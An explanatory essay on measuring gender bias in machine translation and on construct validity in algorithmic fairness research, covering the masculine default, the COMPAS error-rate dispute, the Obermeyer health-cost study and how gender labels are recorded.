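# Measuring gender bias in machine translation, and measurement in fairness research

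## Why does translation force a choice of gender, and when is the choice biased?

Languages differ in how much a speaker must reveal about the gender of the people in a sentence, so a machine translation system often has to add information that its input lacks, or preserve information that it could easily lose. The resulting problems, such as translating a woman doctor as a man, are loosely called gender bias. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, counted 133 papers on gender in automatic translation in the main archive of language-technology research, the earliest from 2016. Many of those papers measure the bias numerically, and what their numbers could mean depends on some facts about grammar and on how "bias" is defined.

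### How languages mark gender

One sentence in three languages shows most of the range of ways languages mark gender. The example comes from *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, an earlier survey by an overlapping team (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021).

| Language | Sentence | Words that show the friend's gender |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | *O iyi bir arkadaş* (he/she – good – a – friend) | none |
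| English | He is a good friend / She is a good friend | the pronoun |
| Spanish | *Él es un buen amigo* / *Ella es una buena amiga* | pronoun, article, adjective and noun |

Spanish, Italian, French and German have grammatical gender. *A Language Index of Grammatical Gender Dimensions* (Gygax, Elmiger and colleagues, 2019) gives three conditions for it: every noun belongs to a class, other words in the sentence agree with the noun's class, and the classes correspond to sex to a considerable degree. For objects, the class is mostly arbitrary. In Spanish, a table is feminine (*la mesa*) and a desk is masculine (*el despacho*). For people, the class usually matches the person's gender, with a few exceptions such as the French *la personne*, which is always feminine.

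English marks gender mainly in its pronouns. Nouns like "teacher" and "neighbour" can refer to anyone, though a few pairs like "actor" and "actress" remain. Hungarian, Finnish and Basque have a single pronoun for "he" and "she" (*ő* in Hungarian, *hän* in Finnish), but their speakers can still specify gender in other ways. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) lists Basque words such as *mutil* (boy) and *emakume* (woman), and two words for a schoolteacher, *maisu* for a man and *andereño* for a woman. A sentence in a "genderless" language can therefore contain a clue to gender, and anyone who builds a test from such sentences has to check for it.

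### Where the choice comes from

"The doctor arrived" has two ordinary Spanish translations, *el doctor llegó* and *la doctora llegó*, but the English writer never had to choose the doctor's gender. Pronouns raise the same problem when translating from Hungarian into English. *Ő egy mérnök* means that somebody is an engineer, and the usual English sentence starts with "he" or "she". The speaker's gender can matter too. "I have been" is *sono stato* in Italian if a man is talking and *sono stata* if a woman is. An article in FBK Magazine, published by the Italian research institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler, describes systems that produce *sono stato* for women as well.

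Human translators have the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never gives the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, but translators into five languages with grammatical gender each made the cook a man or a woman, according to the 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues.

Translation can sometimes avoid a choice of gender. English has the singular "they", and a Spanish translator can sometimes reword a sentence to leave gender out. A system can also show both versions. Google began doing this for single words in 2018, so that "professor" gave both *professoressa* and *professore* in Italian. In the proceedings of the European Association for Machine Translation's *4th Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies (GITT 2026)*, the developer Michal Měchura lists Google, Microsoft, DeepL, Amazon and Apple as companies that now have features for rewriting a translation into another gender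 or form of address. But showing every version quickly becomes unwieldy. Vanmassenhove and Monti, cited in a 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, found that realistic sentences about several people can have more than ten gendered alternatives. For running text, a system normally returns one version with the genders already chosen.

### What counts as an error

Sometimes the source text specifies a person's gender, and a translation that changes it is wrong under any theory of fairness. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so the masculine *el doctor* is an error in a Spanish translation. Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, built the field's best-known test, WinoMT, from sentences of this kind. Recent systems still get some of them wrong. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in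 *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, show ChatGPT output from September 2025 in which a housekeeper referred to as "he" in English became the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" became the masculine *il contadino*.

When a sentence leaves a person's gender open, the rest of the document may well make it clear, perhaps with a clue two paragraphs earlier. But 118 of the 133 papers in the 2025 review worked on single sentences.

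Other source sentences are gender-ambiguous, meaning they leave the gender open. A Spanish translation of "The professor helped the kid" can use *profesor* or *profesora* and *niño* or *niña* without contradicting the English. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumed Identities* that a single translation of such a sentence may be unbiased, while a consistent pattern over many, with certain professions always getting the same gender, is not. Any bias therefore lies in the whole set of translations. Calling the set skewed requires a standard of comparison, such as an even split, the real share of women in each job, or a refusal to guess, and grammar doesn't determine which standard is right.

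The masculine and the feminine can both be errors. Either may misgender a non-binary person, that is, refer to them in gendered language that does not reflect their identity. If the author or client wants a gender-neutral translation, either form breaks that instruction, even if it suits the person. English writers can use "they" or newer pronouns such as "xe", and some Spanish speakers use the ending *-e*, as in *profesore*. In any language, a writer can look for wording that does not mark gender, such as "service" for "waiter" or "waitress".

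The correct translation is much less clear here than in the case of the woman doctor. The people Lauscher and colleagues surveyed disagreed about how to translate the new English pronouns, and the Spanish language academy has rejected non-binary forms for official use. The English source can also be unclear. In *GENDEROUS*, Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems (2025) built a test set that includes sentences with "their", which they describe as an ambiguous or non-binary pronoun. The writer may not know the person's gender, or the person may use "they", and these two cases need different scoring.

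### Why masculine forms win

For years most translation systems learned from parallel text, large collections of sentences paired with human translations. In training, the system takes in a source sentence and assigns a probability to each possible next word of the translation. An algorithm then adjusts the system's internal numbers to make the word the human translator used more probable. The system therefore learns how to assign gender from the training data, without anyone writing a rule for it. If seven in ten Spanish translations of "the doctor" in that data are masculine, the system will give the masculine a probability of about 70% when a new sentence offers no other clue.

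The way a system chooses its translation makes the imbalance larger. It usually returns the most probable wording it can find, and the masculine is the most probable every time, so a masculine share of seven in ten in the data can become nearly ten in ten in the output. Roberts and colleagues, cited in the 2021 survey, showed an effect of this sort for beam search, the usual procedure for finding a probable translation. Beam search favours the more frequent masculine pronouns, while drawing words at random according to their probabilities does not.

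The data lean masculine partly because men do more of the speaking. Women uttered only 30% of the sentences in Europarl, a widely used collection of European Parliament debates. Habit also contributes. In one search of English texts, the linguist Suzanne Romaine found 155 phrases like "woman doctor" or "lady doctor" and only 14 of "male doctor", which suggests that writers assume a plain "doctor" is a man. A good part of the imbalance comes from grammar, because Spanish, French and German writers use the masculine for mixed groups and for people of unknown gender. In Spanish, *los investigadores* can mean researchers in general, while *las investigadoras* can only mean women. Gygax and colleagues trace this generic masculine in French to 17th-century grammarians, who thought men the nobler sex. Before that, pairs like *les auteurs et autrices* were not uncommon.

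Large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems that learn mostly from ordinary text rather than from translation pairs, now do much of the translating. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes the University of Amsterdam's entry to the field's 2026 competition, which uses an LLM to write several candidate translations of each passage and then uses LLMs to pick the best. The Japanese technology blogger 石井 (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that Google's Android translation app in Japan lets people switch between a "classic" model and one based on Gemini, Google's LLM.

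The change of technology has not stopped translation systems from favouring masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues took Basque sentences about people in different occupations and ran them through 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate. All 15 favoured masculine forms in Spanish, and those also tested in French favoured them there too. *ConGA* (2026), which sets out guidelines for annotating gender in translations, reports the same tendency in both models it covers when the English source gives no clue about gender. The strength of the tendency depends on training. In one family of models that Manna and colleagues examined, extra training on translation instructions reduced it.

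Researchers use the term "masculine default" for this tendency to use masculine forms when the source does not require them. The default can be defended with some force for plurals and job titles in general, since *el doctor* is correct Spanish if the masculine is how the language refers to a person of unknown gender. The defence is weaker for one particular doctor, because a Spanish speaker who had met her would call her *la doctora*. It also does not explain translating the Hungarian *ő* as "he", since English has "they". Readers do not seem to take the generic masculine as generic, either. In French experiments that Gygax and colleagues review, people had trouble accepting somebody's sister as one of a group of *musiciens*, even after the experimenters had told them to read the word as covering both sexes.

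### Defaults, stereotypes and harm

The masculine default is easy to confuse with stereotypical assignment, which gives an occupation the gender that people commonly expect. Both make a doctor male, but a pure masculine default would also make a nurse male, while a stereotype would make the nurse female. In February 2025 DeepL and Google Translate followed the stereotype when they turned the Finnish *Hän on lääkäri. Hän on sairaanhoitaja*, which uses the same pronoun twice, into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse". In the Basque study, the masculine default had a much stronger effect than stereotypes. The systems tended to make housekeepers masculine even though 96.5% of housekeepers there are women, and nurse was the only occupation that came out mostly feminine with any consistency across models. Because feminine forms can come from stereotypes, more of them does not always mean less bias,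 as Cho and colleagues noticed when their Korean hairdressers were translated as women.

*Gender bias in machine learning* tries to separate under-representation from stereotyping, using employment figures and statistics from collections of text. It counts a masculine "plumber" as under-representation because 98% of British plumbers in 2023 were men, and a masculine "professor" as a stereotype because only 56% of university teachers were. But the system chose the masculine form both times, quite possibly for the same reason, even though the employment figures differ.

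The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues uses Kate Crawford's category of representational harm, which is harm done by how a group is portrayed. The survey divides it into under-representation (women disappear from a translated text, or non-binary people have no form) and stereotyping (a woman is described as a teacher and a man as a lecturer). Representational harm can also affect people as authors. Hovy and colleagues translated online reviews with commercial systems, then ran the translations through software that guesses a writer's age and gender. The predicted reviewers were older and more often male than the real ones.

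Crawford's other category is allocational harm, in which a system gives or withholds resources. The survey counts translation itself as a resource, and from this derives quality-of-service harm, in which the system works worse for one group than for another. In its example, a woman translating her own biography has to spend time correcting masculine forms, which a man would not need to do.

### What "bias" has meant

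Researchers have used the one word for at least four things, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

- **Wrong gender.** The source says "she" and the translation is masculine. This is the sense behind WinoMT.
- **Skewed defaults.** The source is silent and the output leans one way. Prates and colleagues translated sentences about roughly 1,000 jobs from 12 genderless languages into English and found "she" to be rarer than even the real share of women in those jobs would suggest.
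- **Unequal quality.** Translations are worse for one group overall. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that an ordinary English–French system served male speakers better than female ones.
- **Harm.** The output damages somebody, through how it portrays them or what it costs them.

A system that never misses a stated "she" but writes "he" whenever the source doesn't specify gender would have no bias in the first sense and be as biased as possible in the second. The second sense also allows rival standards, because a system that exactly matched the gender split in the labour market would pass a comparison with employment figures but fail a comparison with an even split.

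The 2021 survey uses a definition from Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, under which a system is biased if it "systematically and unfairly discriminates" against some people in favour of others. Much AI research instead uses a statistical definition, in which bias is a departure from some expected value and can be harmless. "Unfairly" is a moral word, so under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, counting pronouns cannot establish bias without an argument about who is disadvantaged and why that is wrong. Many papers do not make this argument. Of the 108 papers in the 2025 review that were explicitly about gender bias, 58 discussed its social side or possible harms, while the other 50 treated it as a technical or purely linguistic problem. The reviewers also found no consensus on what an unbiased system would be.

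In social science terms, gender bias is a construct, an idea that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into a number, for instance counting how often translations into Italian preserve the gender given by "she" in the source. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a system's answers. Every benchmark for gender bias therefore contains a decision about which of the four meanings to count, whether or not its makers wrote it down, and the validity of the score depends on that decision as much as on the arithmetic.

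## How can a number be tested against the social idea it stands for?

A researcher can count how many translations keep the "she" of an English source, but the count alone does not settle whether it measures gender bias. Social scientists have long had the same trouble with intelligence, political ideology and social class, which nobody can observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the social scientists' methods to research on algorithms under the name "measurement modelling". A researcher who uses them writes down the assumptions that lead from a construct to a number, and tests those assumptions before anybody acts on the number. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many known harms of algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation. Computer scientists tend to overlook the mismatch, in their view, because they treat the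 two as one thing. (Wallach and others later developed the distinction into a framework with four levels.)

### From height to social class

Height is a simple case. Every reading of a ruler combines the person's true height with some error:

measured height = true height + error

A height reading may be wrong because the ruler is at an angle or the person reading it is careless. If the errors average to zero, the mean of many readings gets closer to the true height as readings are added. If single readings typically stray by 1 cm, the mean of 100 independent readings typically strays by about 1 mm.

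Averaging does not remove errors that are mostly in the same direction. Toma and colleagues, whom Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but that men do so more often and by more. Averaging a thousand such profiles would keep the exaggeration and make the gap between men and women look bigger than it is. Even with a perfect ruler, someone has to decide whether height includes shoes and hair, and sitting height may be more useful for a person who uses a wheelchair.

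Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly. The easiest way to operationalise it is to use income as a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. This assumes that status rises and falls exactly with income and that income is recorded correctly.

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than the income suggests. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system could record a claimant's monthly income incorrectly. Human Rights Watch reported that it added up wages over a one-month window whose start depended on the date of the claim. Somebody who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

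A more careful researcher might treat income as status plus some random variation, or also use wealth, education and occupation. Each choice is a different measurement model with its own assumptions, which the researcher has to defend.

### Does the measure repeat?

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test-retest reliability, which a researcher checks by measuring at two different times. Their main example is the "value-added" models that many American school districts use to rate teachers. These models estimate how much of the change in pupils' test scores is due to each teacher. Tim Clifford, a New York middle-school teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, as Cathy O'Neil recounts in her book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much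 in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else.

A retest would also have exposed the fault in Universal Credit. Its developers could have moved the start of the one-month window and watched the same person's income change.

Sometimes a score changes because the thing it measures has changed, as when people get shorter in old age. A reliable measure can also be wrong, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high every morning.

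### Seven aspects of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement means what people say it means and serves its purpose. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of it in 1955. They wanted a way to check tests of traits such as anxiety, for which psychologists had no agreed standard to compare them with. They proposed working out what a theory of the trait predicts and seeing whether the test scores fit. If the theory predicts that anxious people do worse under time pressure, and people who score high on the anxiety test do not, then something is wrong with either the test or the theory.

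Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of construct validity, drawing on later work in psychology, education and political science. They stress that validity is a matter of degree and that no one can fully establish it.

Face validity means that the numbers look plausible. Income has some face validity as a measure of status, since it places a chief executive above a barista. Clifford's two scores have none. The check is subjective, so passing it proves little, but a measure that fails it will probably fail the other checks too.

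Content validity means that the operationalisation covers the whole of the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Arrest is a poor proxy for crime by this standard, because police arrest some people who have done nothing and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Under content validity, Jacobs and Wallach also require researchers to state which understanding of the construct the number is meant to measure, and to combine its components in the right way. One widely used value-added model treats a pupil's score as the district average plus the effects of present and past teachers, weighted by teaching time. Even if test scores were the right component, learning may not be a simple sum of these effects.

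Two more aspects come from a 1959 paper by the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other, well-tested measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means that it correlates with measures of other constructs only as far as the constructs themselves are related. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. A questionnaire on sociability should agree more with observers' ratings of sociability than with a questionnaire on honesty. If it agrees more with the honesty questionnaire, both questionnaires may be measuring how people fill in questionnaires.

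The value-added models showed poor convergent validity in the case of Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher who received a low score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought highly of her. Agreement between measures can also be misleading. Another risk tool based on arrests would probably agree with COMPAS because it would share the same flaw. A measure of socioeconomic status that correlated perfectly with gender would have suspect discriminant validity, since the two are related but not that closely. A gender bias score that mostly followed a system's general translation quality would have the same problem.

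A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct but weren't used to calculate the measure. For example, measurements of height should predict weight to some extent. Machine-learning researchers usually use good prediction in a different sense, to mean getting the same label right on new data. A model could predict arrests very well in that sense and still be bad at predicting anything else about crime.

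Hypothesis validity means that the measure supports interesting hypotheses about the construct. For example, many studies have found that people of lower socioeconomic status have worse health, and measuring status by income would mostly reproduce that finding. Students from wealthy families would be an exception because they have low incomes but good health, which would suggest that the measure needs to include wealth. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between hypothesis validity and predictive validity is blurred, and some traditions merge the two.

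Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use a measure. Samuel Messick, a specialist in educational testing, argued that these effects are part of the case for or against a measure's validity. For example, school districts used value-added scores to decide whether teachers kept their jobs, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. The scores therefore changed the teaching they were supposed to measure. James Popham, another testing specialist, agreed in 1997 that the social effects of tests matter but thought that calling them "validity" made the term less clear. His objection has some merit, since an accurate measure can have terrible uses, but the name makes little difference when deciding whether to use a measure.

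### Health-care cost as a proxy for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. They had its inputs, outputs and objective, which researchers rarely get to see. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the coming year.

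Cost has some merit as a proxy for medical need because sicker people tend to need more expensive treatment. But it also depends on how easily people can get treatment and how much they trust the people offering it. At the hospital in the study, Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick white patient. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

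Black patients made up 17.7% of the people above the cut-off. Jacobs and Wallach cite this figure, rounded to 18%, as evidence of poor discriminant validity, because predicted need varied with race in a way that real need did not. The percentage is weak evidence on its own, since Black patients were only about 12% of the sample and the algorithm therefore selected them at a higher rate than white patients. The comparison with health records shows that 18% was too low. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, and the Black share rose to 46.5%.

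Two common checks would have missed the bias. The developers had already left race out of the data, and the scores predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. To find the bias, someone had to ask whether cost was a good measure of need and have separate data on health.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same patients in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. With total cost as the target, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for chronic conditions. All three targets were defensible, and each algorithm predicted the other two targets reasonably well. When the manufacturer tried a target that combined health and cost, the excess of chronic illness among Black patients with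 the same score fell by 84%.

### Fairness as a contested construct

People may disagree about the best measure of a patient's needs, but they have a fairly similar idea of what they are trying to measure. They often don't share such an idea of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", a phrase the philosopher W. B. Gallie used in 1956 for concepts whose proper meaning people go on disputing, with good arguments on several sides. For example, the philosopher Richard Arneson describes four ways to understand equal opportunity alone, and Jacobs and Wallach doubt that comparing rates between groups could capture more than one or two of them.

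Algorithm researchers had an early argument of this kind about individual and group fairness. Individual fairness requires treating similar people similarly, while group fairness requires treating groups, such as men and women, comparably. A bank that approves the same share of applications from each gender satisfies one common form of group fairness, but it violates individual fairness if it rejects a woman and accepts a man with identical finances. Both ideas are hard to measure, because someone has to decide what makes two people similar, and demographic categories such as race and gender are themselves constructs.

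The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS. The company Northpointe developed the tool, which scores defendants from 1 to 10, and Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats a score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk and reports these results:

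| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not rearrested whom COMPAS had flagged (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those rearrested whom COMPAS had not flagged (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those flagged who were rearrested (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a high score. Northpointe replied that error rates were the wrong test and pointed to the bottom row, which shows that defendants with high scores had roughly the same chance of rearrest in both groups. Researchers call this property predictive parity.

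### Why the tool could not pass both tests

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people each. In Group A, 50 people will reoffend, and in Group B, 30 will. In both groups, the tool misses 40% of the people who reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders whom the tool flags (60% of them) | 30 | 18 |
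| All people whom the tool flags | 50 | 30 |
| Flagged people who do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 12 of 70 = 17% |

Among people who will not reoffend, the tool is more than twice as likely to flag someone in Group A as someone in Group B, although nobody set it to be harsher on Group A. Group A contains more reoffenders, so the tool has to flag more people there to catch the same share of reoffenders. In both groups, 40% of flags are mistakes, so Group A gets more mistaken flags, spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

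Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate), PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) reoffenders. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, or two-thirds when PPV is 60%. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the N × (1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The rate is 1 × 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40 for Group A and 3/7 × 2/3 × 0.6 ≈ 0.17 for Group B.

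If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ. A designer can only choose which measures differ between the groups. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 17% while keeping a PPV of 60% would mean missing 74% of its reoffenders, compared with 40% in Group B. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 40% at the same PPV is impossible, because the tool would have to flag 42 reoffenders and the group has only 30.

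In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity was bound to have unequal error rates. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 7, as some critics of ProPublica had suggested, left a large imbalance in those rates. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores themselves, without any cut-off. Their result does not apply if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

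Unequal false positive rates harm people when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a flag added one year in custody in the example above, people in Group A who would not have reoffended would serve nearly three months longer on average than such people in Group B. If the flag instead brought help, such as a place on a drug treatment programme, Group A would get more of it. Chouldechova therefore attributes the harm to how the score is used.

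The criteria conflict more when the base rates are further apart. If 45% of Group B reoffended instead of 30%, the false positive rates would be 40% and 33%, a difference many people might tolerate. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real datasets in which researchers allowed small differences instead of requiring exact equality. They found many models that came close to satisfying several incompatible criteria at once.

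The formula also treats the base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who respond to the rewards and penalties attached to a classification. A designer can then sometimes adjust these incentives until both groups comply with the law at the same rate, which removes the conflict. But if compliance is systematically harder for one group, perhaps because its members are poorer, the designer has to set different incentives for the two groups, which replaces one inequality with another.

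### A dispute about values or about mathematics?

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS dispute was about values. People who want equal error rates think mistakes should burden both groups equally, while people who want predictive parity think a score should mean the same thing for everyone who receives it. No calculation can decide between these two ideas, and arguing in terms of metrics makes it harder for defendants and their families to take part.

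The course of the dispute largely supports them. ProPublica accepted that, in both groups, about 60% of the people with high scores reoffended, and Northpointe mainly objected to using error rates as a standard of fairness. More data of the same kind would not have resolved the disagreement. Adding criteria would not help much either, since *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a system is fair.

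Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the impossibility results mostly show that several flawed criteria conflict, which need not trouble anyone who has a better idea of fairness. They think a decision-maker should hold everyone to the same standard. A judge, for example, would detain every defendant above a certain risk of committing a crime and release everyone below it. The cut-off depends on how the harm of detention compares with the harm of crime. If a crime does twice as much harm as detaining somebody, the judge should detain people with at least a 50% chance of committing one.

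Such a judge will usually produce unequal false positive rates, because the groups differ in how many people are at high or low risk. The rates can also change for reasons unrelated to fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start pursuing minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that judges release these new defendants because their risk of violence is low. Suppose this adds 50 people to Group A in the worked example, and that the tool flags none of them and none reoffend. The tool still wrongly flags 20 people, but now out of 100 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate drops from 40% to 20%, even though nobody is better off and 50 more people have been arrested.

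Making a tool less accurate can have a similar effect. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel blurred the scores of Black defendants by merging people at high and low risk. The false positive rates matched only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than guesswork. At that point, which Black defendants were detained depended on luck rather than on how dangerous they were.

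These are objections to a measurement. Someone who wants one standard for everyone and checks for it by comparing false positive rates is making a mistake that has nothing to do with values. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the false positive rate has poor discriminant validity as a measure of unequal standards, because it also depends on the mix of people who come before the court. They distinguish disagreement about measurement from disagreement about what fairness is. If they made a mistake, it was to treat the whole COMPAS dispute as the second kind.

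Defenders of equal error rates may have cared all along about how wrongful detention is spread across communities, rather than about detecting unequal standards. If so, the false positive rate measures something close to that, and the cause of the difference matters less. The drug example is a problem for them too, but it mainly shows that they should consider the number of people harmed as well as the rate.

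Corbett-Davies and Goel's approach also depends on value judgments, because somebody has to weigh the harms of detention against those of crime. Using a single cut-off means assuming that detention does the same harm to everyone. They concede that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm, which could justify a different cut-off. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in an expanded paper under the same title, go further and recommend treating fairness as a matter of policy. In one of their examples, a college that follows popular fairness criteria ends up with a class that is both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have had. They recommend that the college decide openly how much it values diversity and preparation, and then design its admissions accordingly. This is close to what Jacobs and Wallach want. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that the question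 matters in practice, because a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

Other writers defend a particular metric, usually calibration, which requires people with the same score to reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. (Predictive parity applies this idea to everyone above a cut-off, and a calibrated score can fail it.) Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates do not track fairness at all, while calibration is necessary for a fair procedure once the cut-offs are right. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) disputes the general claim. It argues that calibration, like equal error rates, may be a requirement in one setting and not in another, so a convincing example from one setting does not show that the metric is required elsewhere.

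Calibration is not enough to show that a score is fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it ignores income and credit history and scores people only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas.

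*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) also rejects the common view that calibration makes a score "mean the same thing" for different groups. COMPAS gives some reason to be wary of that phrase, because whether a score means the same for two people depends on how they are grouped. Its scores are roughly calibrated by race, but among people who scored 7, less than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men.

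A separate problem is that both sides of the COMPAS dispute count a new arrest as reoffending in all their figures. Suppose that 60 out of 100 people in each group commit a new offence, and that police arrest 50 of the 60 in Group A but only 30 in Group B. The records would show reoffending rates of 50% and 30%, as in the worked example, although both groups had reoffended at the same rate. The formula would still hold, but for arrests rather than offences.

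Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge the problem and see no easy solution, but they suggest using arrests for violent offences, where they expect less distortion. On that measure, 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants in Broward County reoffended, which they take as a sign of some real difference between the groups. Jacobs and Wallach are more pessimistic and think a tool built on arrests can only make racist policing worse. Some of this disagreement is about facts, and surveys of victims, for instance, could help show how far arrests differ from offences.

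Arguments about gender bias in translation also mix questions of fact with questions about which standard to use. An experiment could show whether a system's choices in short invented sentences predict its choices in real documents. But no experiment can settle whether translations for a doctor of unstated gender should be split evenly between masculine and feminine or match employment figures.

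## Can gender be recorded as a variable?

Any measure that compares groups needs a label for each person's group. ProPublica could compare false positive rates for Black and white defendants only because it had data on each defendant's race. Similarly, a study of whether translation systems serve men better than women needs a record of each speaker's gender. These labels are themselves measurements and can be wrong, whether somebody ticked a box or a program guessed from a photograph or a first name.

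Suppose a system mistranslates 30% of women's sentences and 10% of men's, and a researcher has 1,000 of each. If one gender label in ten is wrong in both groups, the sentences labelled as women's include 900 by women and 100 by men, and 28% of them are mistranslated. Of the sentences labelled as men's, 12% are mistranslated. The measured gap is therefore 16 percentage points, while the true gap is 20. With groups of equal size, the measured gap is the true gap times (1 − 2e), where e is the share of wrong labels. A researcher who knows e can correct for this. Correction is much harder when the wrong labels mostly affect one kind of person, or when nobody has said what the label should record.

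### What a gender label could mean

*Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) mentions men who perform in drag and go by "she" on stage and "he" the rest of the time. For Daniel, an imaginary British performer of this kind, a box marked "gender" could hold many different things.

| Attribute | What it is | Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Gender identity | The person's own sense of their gender | Man |
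| Gender expression | Clothes, voice and manner | Feminine on stage, masculine at home |
| Perceived gender | What other people take the person to be | A woman to a tourist in the back row, a man to his neighbours |
| Legal sex | The entry in official documents | Male |
| Name | What the person goes by | "Ruby" on the poster, "Daniel" on his bank card |
| Pronouns | The words others use in place of the name | "She" on stage, "he" elsewhere |
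| Grammatical form | The gender of the nouns and adjectives that refer to the person | Feminine in a French review that calls him *la vedette* (the star), a noun that is feminine for everyone |

The question determines which of these a researcher needs. Somebody studying how audiences treat women needs perceived gender, while somebody translating an interview with Daniel needs to know which pronouns he wants in print. People infer perceived gender from cues such as voice, face and movement, according to research cited in *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026).

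Language adds further distinctions. Cao and Daumé use "lexical gender" for gender that is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs". A word can have lexical gender without referring to a particular person, as "son" does in "Every son loves his parents". "Referential gender" arises when a word such as "she" refers to a particular person and marks their gender. "Social gender" covers the roles and traits that a society expects of men and women. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman, although neither the grammar nor the meaning of "cousin" suggests one.

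Most translation tests built from invented sentences need only the linguistic kinds of gender. When a WinoMT sentence calls the doctor "her", the doctor is invented, so there is no gender identity to record. A researcher who reports the score as the system's accuracy "for women" is making a claim about people, although the test covered only pronouns.

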